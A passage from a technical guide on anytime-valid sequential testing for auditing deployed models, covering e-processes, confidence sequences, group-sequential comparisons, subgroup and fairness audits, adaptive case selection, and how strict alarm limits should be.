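With bounds of 40 and 0.15, the test needs about 520 outputs on average when the error rate is 5% and 760 when it is 7%, both well below 1,200. Audits take longest when the error rate is between these two, because the outputs don't clearly favor either rate. At 6%, the average is about 970, and more than a quarter of audits would still have no verdict after 1,200 outputs. The test also ends once it passes a model, so detecting a failure that begins later requires a new test.

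### Confidence sequences

An organisation will usually want an estimate of the error rate as well as a verdict. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a single look, so if the auditor recalculates it every month, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is well above 5%. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, however long the series lasts.

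The auditor constructs one by testing every possible error rate p with its own e-process and keeping those for which the evidence has stayed below 20. A simple choice is to spread the bet evenly over all error rates from 0% to 100%. After x errors in n outputs, the evidence against p is then:

E(p) = 1 / ((n + 1) × P(x))

Here P(x) is the binomial probability of exactly x errors in n outputs when the error rate is p. With five errors in January's 100 outputs, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 16%. With 60 errors in 1,200 outputs, it runs from 3.0% to 7.7%, about twice as wide as the ordinary interval of 3.8% to 6.2%. A bet concentrated on rates near 5% would give a somewhat narrower interval.

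An auditor can also pass a model once the whole interval lies below 7%. Sokolova and Sokolov compared this approach with a direct bet in simulated trials of a treatment whose true benefit was 3 percentage points, when a benefit of 10 was needed to make it worthwhile. Waiting for the confidence sequence to exclude 10 points stopped 14% of the trials early, while betting directly against a 10-point benefit stopped 54%. Part of the gap arises because the direct bet was allowed a higher error rate, 10%. Still, the intervals are better suited to describing a model's performance than to stopping an audit quickly.

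### The price compared with planned looks

Three simulation studies compare anytime-valid tests with group-sequential tests, each under different assumptions about how the data arrive and how much the analyst knows in advance.

Sokolova and Sokolov assumed a known maximum of 200 patients in each of two groups, with success rates of 30% and 45% and a one-sided alpha of 2.5%. With 20 equally spaced looks, an O'Brien–Fleming boundary had 86% power and the e-process had 72%. With five looks, the boundary had 87% power and the e-process had 69%. In the 20-look design, both methods stopped after an average of about 140 patients per group when the treatment worked, so the e-process detected fewer real effects without reducing the average number of patients needed.

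In the same study, the ranking reverses when analysts look after every pair of patients, with 75% power for the e-process and only 10% for the group-sequential test. That result appears to be an artefact. The group-sequential test had a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, although it was calibrated for 2.5%. If the first two treated patients respond and the first two controls don't, the estimated standard error is zero and the z statistic is infinite, so no boundary can prevent an alarm. This happens 4.4% of the time when the treatment has no effect and 9.9% when it works, almost exactly the reported false-alarm rate and power. The reported average of 180 patients per group also fits a tenth of the trials stopping at the second pair and the rest running to 200. Ignoring the first few patients would remove the problem.

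Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* covers online experiments, in which the company usually analyses new data once a day. Its simulations compared two groups of 500 users, with a difference of 0.2 standard deviations and a one-sided alpha of 5%. A single test at the end would have about 93% power.

| Method | Power, 14 looks | Power, 56 looks | Power, look after every observation |
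|---|---|---|---|
| Group-sequential, maximum known | 90–93% | 89–93% | not tested |
| Group-sequential, planned for 750 per group | 72–83% | 71–82% | not tested |
| Anytime-valid tests | 67–72% | 69–75% | 71–77% |
| Alpha divided by the number of looks | 75% | 62% | 40% |

The ranges cover different spending functions and settings. When the analyst knew the maximum, group-sequential tests were clearly better. When the analyst expected 750 users per group and only 500 arrived, a spending function that saves most of its alpha for the end did no better than the anytime-valid tests. Underestimating the maximum was worse. When the analyst expected 250 per group and 500 arrived, the group-sequential tests' false-alarm rate rose to 7–8% despite a correction, while the anytime-valid tests stayed at 3% or less. With only 14 looks, dividing alpha by the number of looks was better than any anytime-valid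 test.

Kurennoy and colleagues checked a shop's customer orders continuously and estimated the maximum sample size from the previous six months. When they cut the value of one group's orders by 20%, a single test at the end detected the change 69% of the time, their own constant-boundary test 68%, and an O'Brien–Fleming-type spending test 59%. The best of the anytime-valid tests that kept to the intended false-alarm rate detected the change 23% of the time. These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the constant-boundary test gained power by running past its planned maximum. When it stopped on time, its power was 45%. Most of the anytime-valid tests also used settings meant for a few hundred observations, far fewer than the number of orders the shop received.

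Spotify attributes part of the power lost in anytime-valid tests to data that arrive in batches, because the analyst skips the looks in between. In the running example, checking the e-process only at the end of each month reduces its power from 72% to about 67%. An auditor can recover this loss by recording the order in which the outputs were drawn. When the month's labels arrive, the auditor updates the e-process one output at a time and raises the alarm if it reached 40 at any point, even if it has fallen since. This is valid provided the order doesn't depend on the labels, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the e-process ever reaches 40 under the null hypothesis. The auditor still can't raise the alarm until the end of the month.

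### Which audits suit which test

For an annual verdict on 1,200 labels, a group-sequential test is better. The organisation knows the maximum number of labels, they arrive in monthly batches, and the O'Brien–Fleming plan with exact limits has 81% power, compared with 72%. Clinical regulators also know these methods well, and Sokolova and Sokolov recommend them as the default for trials with a fixed schedule.

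An e-process is most useful when auditors can't or won't keep to a plan. If the evidence stands at 15 in December, the auditor can order another 300 labels and continue, although the same decision would break the guarantee of a test planned for 1,200 labels. Managers can ask for extra looks because the last result worried them. Auditors can also use earlier results to choose which cases to label next, if the bets account for each case's chance of selection, as in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They can multiply the evidence from separate audits, as long as the audits test the same claim and each new one is a fair bet given the earlier ones.

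An organisation can run a group-sequential test and an e-process on the same labels, using the test for the yearly verdict and the e-process for a record over the model's lifetime. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trials of a treatment that worked, both methods detected the effect in 72% of them, only the group-sequential test did in 14%, and only the e-process did in 0.2%. The e-process therefore adds very little detection within a planned period, but it becomes useful after the plan has ended. As with a CUSUM run alongside a yearly test, the two methods have to share the false-alarm allowance if either can trigger action.

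### Checking which model a gateway serves

Some companies buy access to language models through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to models from many suppliers. A dishonest or badly configured gateway could send some requests to a cheaper model than the one advertised. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents an audit called IRIS that needs only the returned text. The auditor requests short random strings, such as 16 binary digits, because models are bad at producing random output and each model's strings show different patterns. A classifier then scores how unusual each string would be for the advertised model.

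IRIS normally uses a small pilot to fix the number of queries before the audit begins. In 85% of simulated audits with 80 queries, it detected a gateway that diverted 30% of requests, and its false-alarm rate averaged 1.7%. These figures cover the 218 of 272 model pairs that an advance check had found easy enough to tell apart.

In a separate simulation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed number of queries with an e-process and with Wald's test, each with an alpha of 5% and a maximum of 200 queries. The gateway again diverted 30% of requests. The e-process stopped after about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different size of the same model, and after about 68 when it was a distinct model. Its detection rate was above 99%. These averages were comparable to the fixed number. When the gateway diverted every request, the averages fell to 8 and 17. On honest gateways, the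 e-process raised a false alarm in 0.45% of runs and Wald's test in 2.35%.

The e-process lost little here because the substitutes were easy to recognise. When only the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, changed slightly, the e-process raised an alarm in fewer than 1% of runs and used all 200 queries in the rest. Zhang and colleagues still prefer a fixed number of queries because a client can work out the cost before the audit starts. Knowing the cost in advance matters more when each label takes an expert's time than when queries are cheap.

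Sequential testing can't correct a badly estimated baseline. IRIS, for example, has to estimate how often the honest model gives unusual answers. For one pair of models, the false-alarm rate of the 80-query audit was 56%. Such high rates arose when the sample from the honest model happened to contain no unusual answers, so any later one looked suspicious. An e-process with the same wrong baseline would lose its guarantee on false alarms. The organisation in the running example avoids this problem because it chooses the 5% limit instead of estimating it.

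### Other uses on deployed language models

Many companies now use one language model to grade another's answers, so a falling score may mean that the grader has changed rather than the product. To tell which has changed, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps 200 answers with fixed human labels and has the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. A change in the product can't affect those answers, so an e-process on the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels detects only changes in the grader.

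Li compared the e-process with the common practice of repeating a z-test on recent results after every new observation. When nothing had changed, the z-test raised false alarms in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. The e-process did so in about 3% of runs, within its allowed rate of 10%. It also detected a real switch between two versions of Google's Gemini in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. A CUSUM-type method with a calibrated threshold had few false alarms but detected the switch in only 8% of runs on the first dataset and 40% on the second. The 60 runs reuse the same 1,500 or so items, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 60 separate deployments, but the z-test's false alarm rates are too high to be due to chance.

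When the audit had only 50 answers with fixed labels and re-scored them a quarter as often, most simulated changes in the grader looked like a decline in the product. An audit that relies on human reviewers could similarly give each new reviewer some old cases with settled labels.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors live services. Every few hours, the system sends 800 short requests to a service, compares the answers with an earlier baseline, and adds the result to a running total of evidence based on e-values. In controlled tests, it detected most changes at the next check, including a new model version and a compressed copy of the same model, but it needed 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature. In December 2025, it flagged one provider, which confirmed that it had switched hardware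 after a failure.

One confirmed alarm is encouraging, but Leshin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. Every check also uses the same baseline until the system declares a change. If that baseline is unusual by chance, all the later comparisons will tend to look suspicious, and multiplying their evidence as if each were a fair bet could produce too many alarms.

E-processes can also monitor a single answer while a model is still producing it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method called E-valuator, in which a second model scores each step. The evidence that an answer is wrong is the probability of those scores for a wrong answer divided by their probability for a right one. Both probabilities have to be estimated from a calibration sample of past answers, so the guarantee, which would otherwise be exact, holds only with high probability, depending on that sample.

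*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies the approach to credit models with monthly data. It takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests whether they fall on the loans that the model rated as risky. A recession that raises defaults in general would not by itself trigger the alarm. The test therefore checks how the model ranks borrowers, and its overall error rate needs a separate audit.

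## Audits that follow many subgroups or choose cases as they go

A model can stay within its limit overall and still fail one group of people badly. Suppose the outputs in the running example fall into ten equal subgroups, with an error rate of 4% in nine and 14% in the tenth. The overall rate is then 5%. The auditor has to check each subgroup to find such a failure, and checking ten subgroups every month gives 120 chances of a false alarm a year instead of twelve.

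If ten subgroups were checked monthly, using new data each time and a 2.5% false-alarm rate per check, at least one check would raise a false alarm in 95% of years. Testing a cumulative total for each subgroup instead lowers the false-alarm rate over twelve uncorrected looks to about 10% per subgroup and about 65% for the ten together. Both figures are too low, because each subgroup supplies only ten outputs in January, when two errors are enough to reach a z of 1.96. A model with a 5% error rate makes two or more errors in ten outputs 8.6% of the time, so the chance that at least one subgroup raises a false alarm in January alone is 59%.

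### Dividing alpha among the subgroups

The simplest correction divides the 2.5% alpha equally among the ten subgroups, giving each 0.25%, and then distributes each share over the year with a spending function. With the O'Brien–Fleming type, the threshold is again a fixed number of errors above expectation. For a subgroup with 120 labels a year, that number is 7.2 under the normal approximation but 8.5 when calculated from exact binomial probabilities.

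A subgroup therefore triggers the alarm at 9 errors in January, 12 by June and 15 by December. The January limit is nearly useless, since 9 of the 10 outputs would have to be wrong. Spreading the 0.25% evenly over the year would lower that limit to 5.

The table shows the chance of detecting a failure in one subgroup by December, compared with the chance in an audit that follows only that subgroup and gives it the whole 2.5%.

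| Error rate in the subgroup | Followed alone, alpha 2.5% | One of ten, alpha 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15% | 3% |
| 10% | 57% | 25% |
| 15% | 96% | 83% |
| 20% | over 99% | 99% |

Power is low at 7% mostly because there are 120 labels instead of 1,200, and dividing alpha reduces it further. The organisation would need about 1,900 labels per subgroup, or 19,000 a year, to detect a 7% rate in each with 85% power.

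The correction lowers the chance of detection much less when the failure is large. If one subgroup has a 15% error rate and the others have 5%, the overall rate is 6%. A pooled test in December would raise an alarm in about 37% of such years, while the subgroup limits would raise one in at least 83%. But if all ten subgroups have a 7% error rate, the chance that any of them reaches its limit is about 25%, compared with 81% for the pooled O'Brien–Fleming plan.

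Extra measures divide alpha in the same way. An auditor who follows the error rate, missed illnesses and false warnings in each of ten subgroups runs 30 tests, each at a significance level of 0.083%. As with repeated looks, dividing alpha keeps the overall false-positive rate within its limit even though the measures overlap.

Choosing three subgroups in advance instead of ten raises the chance of detecting a 10% error rate in one of them from 25% to about 36%. The shares can also be unequal. For example, the organisation could give 1% to its high-risk patients and divide the other 1.5% among the remaining subgroups.

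### Combining the evidence

Dividing alpha treats each subgroup as if the others had nothing to add. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, combine the evidence instead. They call the sequence of results from one subgroup a *stream*, and test a *global null hypothesis*, which is that the model works as intended in every stream. Each stream has its own e-process, the running bet against the null hypothesis described in the last section. They compare four ways of merging k of them:

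- **Bonferroni:** raise the alarm when the largest value reaches k/alpha.
- **Average:** raise it when the mean of the values reaches 1/alpha.
- **Product:** raise it when all the values multiplied together reach 1/alpha.
- **Balanced:** raise it when half the average plus half the product reaches 1/alpha.

With ten subgroups and an alpha of 2.5%, the Bonferroni threshold is 400 and the other thresholds are 40. The next table applies the rules to two invented sets of results.

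| Evidence in the ten subgroups | Largest (limit 400) | Average (limit 40) | Product (limit 40) | Balanced (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 in every subgroup | 1.6 | 1.6 | 110 | 56 |
| 1,000 in one, 0.5 in each of the others | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 51 |

Multiplying the subgroups' e-processes works best when many subgroups each show a little evidence, while averaging is best when one shows a lot. In the running example, if every subgroup uses the bet designed for a 7% error rate, the product is the e-process for the pooled sample. It grows on average only if at least five of the ten subgroups have a 7% rate, because each subgroup at 5% tends to reduce it.

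Averaging avoids that loss, but one subgroup then has to reach roughly 400 by itself. At a 15% error rate, with a bet designed for that rate, this takes about 85 outputs, or nearly nine months, whereas at a 7% error rate it would take 13 years.

Multiplying also requires the streams to be independent. If the subgroups overlap, as women and people over 65 do, a wrong output for someone in both would count twice. Averaging is valid whether or not the streams are independent.

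### What the experiments found

Bharti and colleagues prove upper bounds on the average time to an alarm. The main term of the product's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/k when all k streams deviate, but contains k ln k when only one does. The balanced rule has the better bound in both cases. However, adding streams can't shorten the wait indefinitely. If every stream deviates by ε, the product's bound also contains a term of (1/ε²) ln(1/ε²), which doesn't shrink with k because the auditor still has to learn how to bet on each stream.

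A simulation of 250 streams was run 1,000 times with an alpha of 1%. In the streams that deviated, the average result was off by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Share of streams that deviate | Result |
|---|---|
| 1% | Bonferroni, average and balanced were fastest and nearly identical; the product had raised no alarm after 1,000 steps |
| 30% | All four took about the same time, typically 140 to 200 steps |
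| 75% | Product and balanced typically finished within 50 steps; the other two took longer |

Each step used one observation from every stream, so 50 steps required 12,500 observations. That is feasible when labels are automatic, but it is far more than an audit can collect if it pays experts for 100 labels a month.

A second experiment used ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies medical images, on ten kinds of image. The test compared the model's predicted probabilities with the true labels. The predictions were off by at least five percentage points for eight of the ten kinds, and the product and balanced rules were fastest. After the team corrected the predictions for every kind except colon endoscopy, where the bias was about nine points, Bonferroni and the average were fastest, with the balanced rule close behind.

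The uncorrected biases ranged from 31 points too high for brain CT to 30 points too low for CT scans of Covid-19 patients. Their simple average is half a point, so an audit that checked the average bias over an equal mixture of the groups would have found almost none. The balanced rule is a good default for independent subgroups, since an auditor seldom knows in advance how widely a failure will spread.

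### Finding which subgroup failed

An alarm from a merged test means that at least one subgroup has failed, but it does not show which. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) uses *closed testing* to identify the subgroup. The auditor runs a merged test on every combination of subgroups, and declares that a subgroup has failed only when every combination containing it has raised an alarm. With three subgroups, the auditor declares that the first has failed only after alarms for that subgroup alone, for both pairs that include it, and for all three together. With ten subgroups there are 1,023 combinations, which a computer can handle.

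Their merged test also improves on the balanced rule, which is efficient when one stream or all of them have failed but generally not when the number is in between. They average the products over every possible set of failing streams, so the sets that fit the data come to dominate the average.

One of their simulations, which resembles the running example, is a cancer trial with ten groups of at most 31 patients each. It tests whether each group's response rate is 5% or 25%. A single response multiplies a group's evidence by five, so the evidence often jumps well past the threshold. As a result, the usual threshold of 1/alpha produced false alarms at only a third to two-fifths of the permitted rate. Exact thresholds, calculated for the fixed maximum number of patients, were 40–52% lower. Across 41 simulated set-ups, the method needed a median of 31% fewer patient results than a Bonferroni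 test with planned looks to reach its first correct finding.

Dubey and Huo prove that other streams can only reduce the penalty for watching several at once, not add information about whether a particular subgroup has failed. For a subgroup with ten cases a month, the power in the "followed alone" column above is therefore about the best an auditor can hope for.

### Fairness audits as sequential tests

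A fairness audit compares subgroups with each other, which takes more data than comparing each one with a fixed limit, as the tests so far do. If half of the 1,200 outputs in the running example come from men and half from women, a gap between error rates of 5% and 7% is about 1.5 standard errors. A two-point gap between the whole sample's error rate and the 5% limit is 3.2 standard errors.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, test whether a model gives two groups the same average output. The auditor takes one output from each group and bets on the difference, so the evidence after each pair is:

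new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × (output for group A − output for group B))

The auditor chooses the stake λ before seeing the pair. The bet is fair if the groups have equal averages. The alarm goes off when the auditor's wealth from the bets reaches 1/alpha times its starting value.

They compared this with repeated fixed-size tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Testing each new batch at the full alpha was occasionally faster than betting, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. Halving alpha for each new batch controlled false alarms but made detection slow. Betting kept its false-alarm rate within alpha and was almost always the fastest method at any given false-alarm rate.

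For more than two groups, Chugg and colleagues compare each group with the next one on the list, so ten groups need nine comparisons instead of 45. This divides alpha among fewer tests but can miss a gradual pattern. If the average output rises by one point from each group to the next, the first and last groups differ by nine points, but the groups in each comparison differ by only one. The time to an alarm is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so detection could take about 81 times as long as it would if the first and last groups were compared directly.

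Exact equality is also a stricter standard than most organisations need. Chugg and colleagues show how to allow a tolerance, and Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, build their audit around one. Their null hypothesis is that the gap between two groups is at most five percentage points. They measure it in two ways:

- *Statistical parity* compares how often each group gets a positive decision, such as a loan approval, and needs no labels.
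- *Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison only among people whose correct answer is positive, so it needs labels.

After each query, the audit compares how well the data fit a gap above five points with how well they fit a smaller one. It stops and reports a violation or compliance when the difference in fit is large enough, and is inconclusive if it reaches 4,000 queries or runs out of cases. Some auditors see only the model's decisions, while others also see its probabilities or *logits*, the raw scores behind them. The table gives results on two datasets for one of the models, which predicts whether people earn over $50,000. The groups are men and women, and each figure comes from 20 runs.

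| Dataset and measure | True gap | Average queries, decisions only | Average queries, logits | Correct verdicts, decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California census, statistical parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 708 | 75% |
| Adult, statistical parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 77 | 100% |
| California census, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 3,329 | 70% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 2,512 | 20% |

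Nearly all the audits that failed to reach a correct verdict were inconclusive. Gaps close to the tolerance were the hardest to judge, as they are for error rates. A fixed sample of up to 4,000 cases gave the right verdict at least 95% of the time. Part of that advantage comes from the test design, because for equal opportunity on the Adult data, the fixed sample contained all 3,362 available cases, which also defined the right answer.

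Access to logits cut the number of queries for statistical parity by more than half but made little difference for equal opportunity. An audit of logits also tests the gap in average scores, so it can finish quickly without testing the decisions people receive. Pitsiorlas and colleagues took their stopping limits from Wald's test and don't claim exact error rates for them. An organisation that needs a guaranteed false-alarm rate should use the betting version.

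### Letting early results choose the next cases

An auditor who finds an error will naturally look for more like it. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) shows that an auditor can use past results to choose which stream to sample next and still control false alarms for the global null hypothesis. But the streams must be defined in advance, and people who test language models often discover weak spots as they go, with perhaps 10 to 50 cases in all.

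Such an audit can't estimate the model's average performance. Suppose an auditor checks 10 random outputs, finds one error in a handwritten form, then checks 20 more handwritten forms and finds six errors. Seven of the 30 outputs are wrong, or 23%, but that figure mostly reflects where the auditor looked. Weighting could correct the estimate if the auditor had recorded each case's chance of selection, as Chugg and colleagues show, but an expert following a hunch has no such probabilities to record.

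Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, therefore test for the existence of a failure instead. They define a *failure mode* as a subgroup that makes up at least a set share of cases, 5% in their experiments, and has accuracy below a set limit. The audit has two opposed null hypotheses:

- The *model's null hypothesis* is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the model has failed the audit.
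- The *auditor's null hypothesis* is that, within a budget of m cases, the auditor's strategy will settle on failing subgroups and keep choosing them. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this particular audit.

The test for a failure and the test for a pass each have their own e-process, and the audit ends when either e-process reaches 1/alpha. The auditor doesn't need to divide alpha between them, because both hypotheses can't be true at once. The test for a failure starts with the first case, but the test for a pass can't start until case m. Before then the auditor might still find a failure, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test for a pass can do better than chance.

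A failure can take few cases to prove. For example, with an accuracy limit of 85% and an alpha of 5%, the evidence has to reach 20 to prove a failure. If the auditor bets that accuracy in the chosen subgroup is 60%, each wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 2.67 and each right one by 0.71. When the true accuracy is 60%, the evidence reaches 20 after about 16 cases.

Passing a subgroup takes longer than failing one. With a budget of 40 cases and a bet on 95% accuracy, a subgroup that is 95% accurate would need about 59 more cases to pass. These samples are small because the failure is large and the auditor is already looking where it occurs. Detecting the rise from 5% to 7% in the running example takes about 980 outputs, and choosing cases cleverly doesn't reduce that number if the rise affects all cases equally.

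### Adaptive and pre-specified audits compared

Zhou and colleagues' first experiment used 448 difficult science questions and simulated a model that was weak in chemistry. Their automatic auditor retrained a small neural network after every answer to predict where the model would fail, then drew the next case from the subgroup it predicted to be weakest. When it found no such subgroup, it explored. The pre-specified audits either sampled evenly across subjects or used a prediction model trained beforehand on 30 cases. Each audit used at most 250 cases, and the team ran 100 simulations of each situation.

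The adaptive audits found the failure substantially more often than the pre-specified audits, which often passed models that had a failure mode. The best adaptive version also adjusted its bets to the failure rate it was seeing and spread its stake over different starting points to allow for time spent learning. When no failure existed, all the methods usually passed the model, but the stronger auditors needed more cases to do so.

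Zhou and colleagues report conclusions from as few as 20 observations. An auditor that knew the location of the failure needed 15 to 25 observations, and those that had to find it needed more. The comparison also favours the adaptive audits somewhat, because the pre-specified ones combine all cases in a single running total, where good results in physics and biology offset bad ones in chemistry. Averaging separate e-processes for each subject would have been a stronger baseline.

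The second experiment used real errors from a language model that had extracted information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and 11 categories fell below the limit of 83%. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and its best version again did better than all the pre-specified audits except one designed with advance knowledge of where to look.

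### When a pass applies to the whole model

A pass shows only that this auditor's strategy did not keep finding failures. Zhou and colleagues prove that the conclusion extends to the whole model if the strategy is *consistent*, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the strategy will eventually settle on failing subgroups. A strategy can meet this condition if it keeps some random sampling and learns from all the results, but not if the auditor follows hunches and never explores elsewhere.

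Even then, the proof applies only as the budget grows without limit. A consistent auditor with a budget of 40 cases can still miss a failure, and a subgroup that makes up less than 5% of cases doesn't count as a failure mode. If the auditor writes the test cases instead of drawing them from real use, a pass applies only to that mixture of cases.

Adaptive methods can also detect change over time. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for text and images that compares new data with a sample from before the change and keeps updating its estimate of what has changed. On three real datasets, including one from software that writes clinical notes, it detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed target. Like a CUSUM, it controls the average time between false alarms. The proof requires a large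 comparison sample, although 30 cases were enough in the paper's tests.

The organisation in the running example could keep its 100 random outputs a month for the yearly verdict and add 20 a month that a reviewer chooses freely. The chosen cases need their own e-process and share of alpha, and errors found in them must not be included in the yearly count.

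## Choosing which error to control and reporting the result

In most of the audits so far, the auditor presumes the model is acceptable and looks for evidence that it isn't. An auditor can also presume the model is unacceptable until the data show otherwise. Gondara and colleagues do this at the British Columbia registry, where the null hypothesis is that the model and the experts differ by at least the permitted margin. Extra looks make false alarms more likely under the first presumption and false passes more likely under the second.

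### Which claim needs proof

In the running example, the null hypothesis is that the error rate is at most 5%, and a single look in December triggers an alarm at 75 errors. Suppose the organisation instead starts from the null hypothesis that the rate is at least 7%, and passes the model only if it rejects that hypothesis. At 7%, the expected count is 84 errors with a standard deviation of 8.8, so with an alpha of 2.5% the model passes if it makes at most 66 errors. A model with a true rate of 5% would pass about 81% of the time.

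A count from 67 to 74 is not enough to prove either claim, so the model stays in use under the first audit but does not pass the second. The next table shows a hypothetical year of quarterly looks with no correction for repeated looks.

| End of month | Errors so far | Alarm if at least (model presumed acceptable) | Pass if at most (model presumed unacceptable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 11 | 23 | 12 |
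| June | 32 | 41 | 29 |
| September | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| December | 74 | 75 | 66 |

The first audit never raises an alarm. The second passes the model in March, after finding few errors early on by chance, and stops. Had it continued, it would have found 74 errors by December, eight more than the limit for a pass. Four uncorrected looks raise the chance of passing a model with a 7% error rate from about 2% to about 5%, and monthly looks raise it further.

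The correction is the same as for alarms, but in the other direction. With four looks, an O'Brien–Fleming boundary passes the model if it has made at most 3 errors by March, 24 by June, 45 by September or 66 by December, so a model with 11 errors in March would not pass at that look.

The null hypothesis also determines who benefits from a small sample. With 100 labels and an alarm at ten errors, a model with a 7% error rate goes undetected 84% of the time. If the supplier has to disprove a 7% rate with the same 100 labels, the model can make at most one error, and a model with a 5% rate would pass only about 4% of the time. A supplier who has to show that the error rate is below 7% has a reason to pay for more labels.

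Dolin and colleagues' null hypothesis is that performance is still acceptable, yet they describe one of their tests as particularly useful for demonstrating sustained performance. The test can't demonstrate this, because a lack of alarms may only mean that there were too few labels. To show that performance has held up, they would have to reverse the hypotheses.

The first presumption suits a model with a good record that people already rely on. The second is better when a false pass would remove a safeguard, such as a radiologist's check of every scan. An organisation can also use both limits, raising an alarm at 75 or more errors, passing the model at 66 or fewer, and giving no verdict in between. As in Zhou and colleagues' adaptive audits, it doesn't need to divide alpha between the two limits.

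### How strict a safety alarm should be

A higher alpha can be justified because a false alarm may lead only to an investigation, while a missed failure can harm people for months. The FDA accepts a version of this argument in its guidance on clinical trial monitoring committees, which says that stopping a trial for harm usually requires "less rigorous proof" than stopping it for benefit. But the guidance also warns that comparing many kinds of side effect produces false positives, and it sometimes calls for firmer proof of harm, for example when the treatment also appears to work.

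Surveillance of drugs already on the market tends to be stricter. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* treats monthly analyses of accumulating health records as multiple tests that need correction to keep the stated type I error rate. The usual method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which compares the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting level of risk with their likelihood under no extra risk. Silva and Maro report that most methods in this field use alpha spending.

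A cautious method can be slow to raise a signal. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* compared three methods on 1,000 simulated sets of reports about pain from pelvic mesh implants. All three eventually raised a signal in every set, but MaxSPRT did so after the original detection date, the end of 2014, in 16.6% of sets, while each of the others was later than that date in less than 2%. All three methods corrected for multiple comparisons, so correction alone can't explain the delay.

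The main argument against loose limits is that people stop responding to frequent false alarms. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites studies of drug-safety alerts in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them. Those clinicians probably saw far more alerts than an audit would produce, so the comparison is weak for an organisation with one model. It is stronger for an organisation with 200 models. If all 200 were exactly at their limit, the organisation would investigate about five a year at an alpha of 2.5% and about 20 at 10%.

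Suppose an organisation audits 100 models, of which 90 have a 5% error rate and ten have a 7% rate. The table shows results for two possible losses from a missed failure, measured in units of the loss from a false alarm, which is one investigation. The figures are approximate.

| Monthly looks | False alarms | Missed failures | Total cost if a miss costs 3 | Total cost if a miss costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
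| O'Brien–Fleming, alarm at 17 errors above expectation | 2 | 1.9 | 8 | 59 |
| Same shape, alarm at 12 errors above expectation | 9 | 0.7 | 11 | 30 |
| No correction, z of 1.96 every month | 10 | 1.0 | 13 | 40 |

The stricter plan does less harm on average until a missed failure is about six times as harmful as a false alarm. Above that ratio, it is better to accept more false alarms. If only one model in 100 has failed, the break-even ratio rises to about 60, so the choice also depends on how often models fail.

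The argument for loose limits can justify a larger alpha, but it doesn't justify leaving the looks uncorrected. In the table, the second and third plans have similar false-alarm rates, and the one designed for that rate misses fewer failures. Uncorrected monthly looks are in effect Pocock's rule with an alpha of about 11%. They also catch large failures early, an advantage not shown in the table, but an organisation that wants this can choose Pocock's rule deliberately and know its false-alarm rate.

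In the *KAISEN* study, doubling the alarm limit reduced false alarms but delayed detection, raising the number of patients scored by a degraded model before an alarm from about 1,800 to 3,400. *KAISEN* recommends no default limit and advises weighing the clinical harm from delay against the work of reviewing false alarms.

A false alarm does much more harm if it takes a useful model out of service. Suppose a model with a 5% error rate produces 4,000 outputs a month and replaced a process with a 9% error rate. Returning to the old process for three months because of a false alarm would add 480 wrong answers. Missing a rise from 5% to 7% for a whole year would add 960, only twice as many, so the strict plan would be better. Even if the model's error rate did rise to 7%, it should be repaired rather than withdrawn, because the old process would make more errors.

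An organisation can set two limits. Reaching the looser one prompts an investigation, and reaching the stricter one leads to a formal finding of failure. The investigation doesn't affect the false-alarm rate of the formal finding as long as it doesn't change the model, the labels or the sampling.

### The Bayesian objection

Many Bayesian statisticians think the number of looks shouldn't affect the conclusion. They multiply the *prior odds*, which express how likely a failure seemed before the audit, by the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data if the model has failed divided by their probability if it hasn't. The result is the *posterior odds* of failure.

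If the only possible error rates are 5% and 7%, the Bayes factor equals the e-process from the earlier section. With 76 errors in 1,200 outputs, it is about 5. If one model in ten fails, the prior odds of failure are 1 to 9, so the probability that this model has failed is about 37%, whether the auditor looked once or every day. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that even undisclosed optional stopping does no harm if the experimenter reports the Bayes factor. It adds that a conventional frequentist who leaves out the stopping rule is doing something "no better than making up data".

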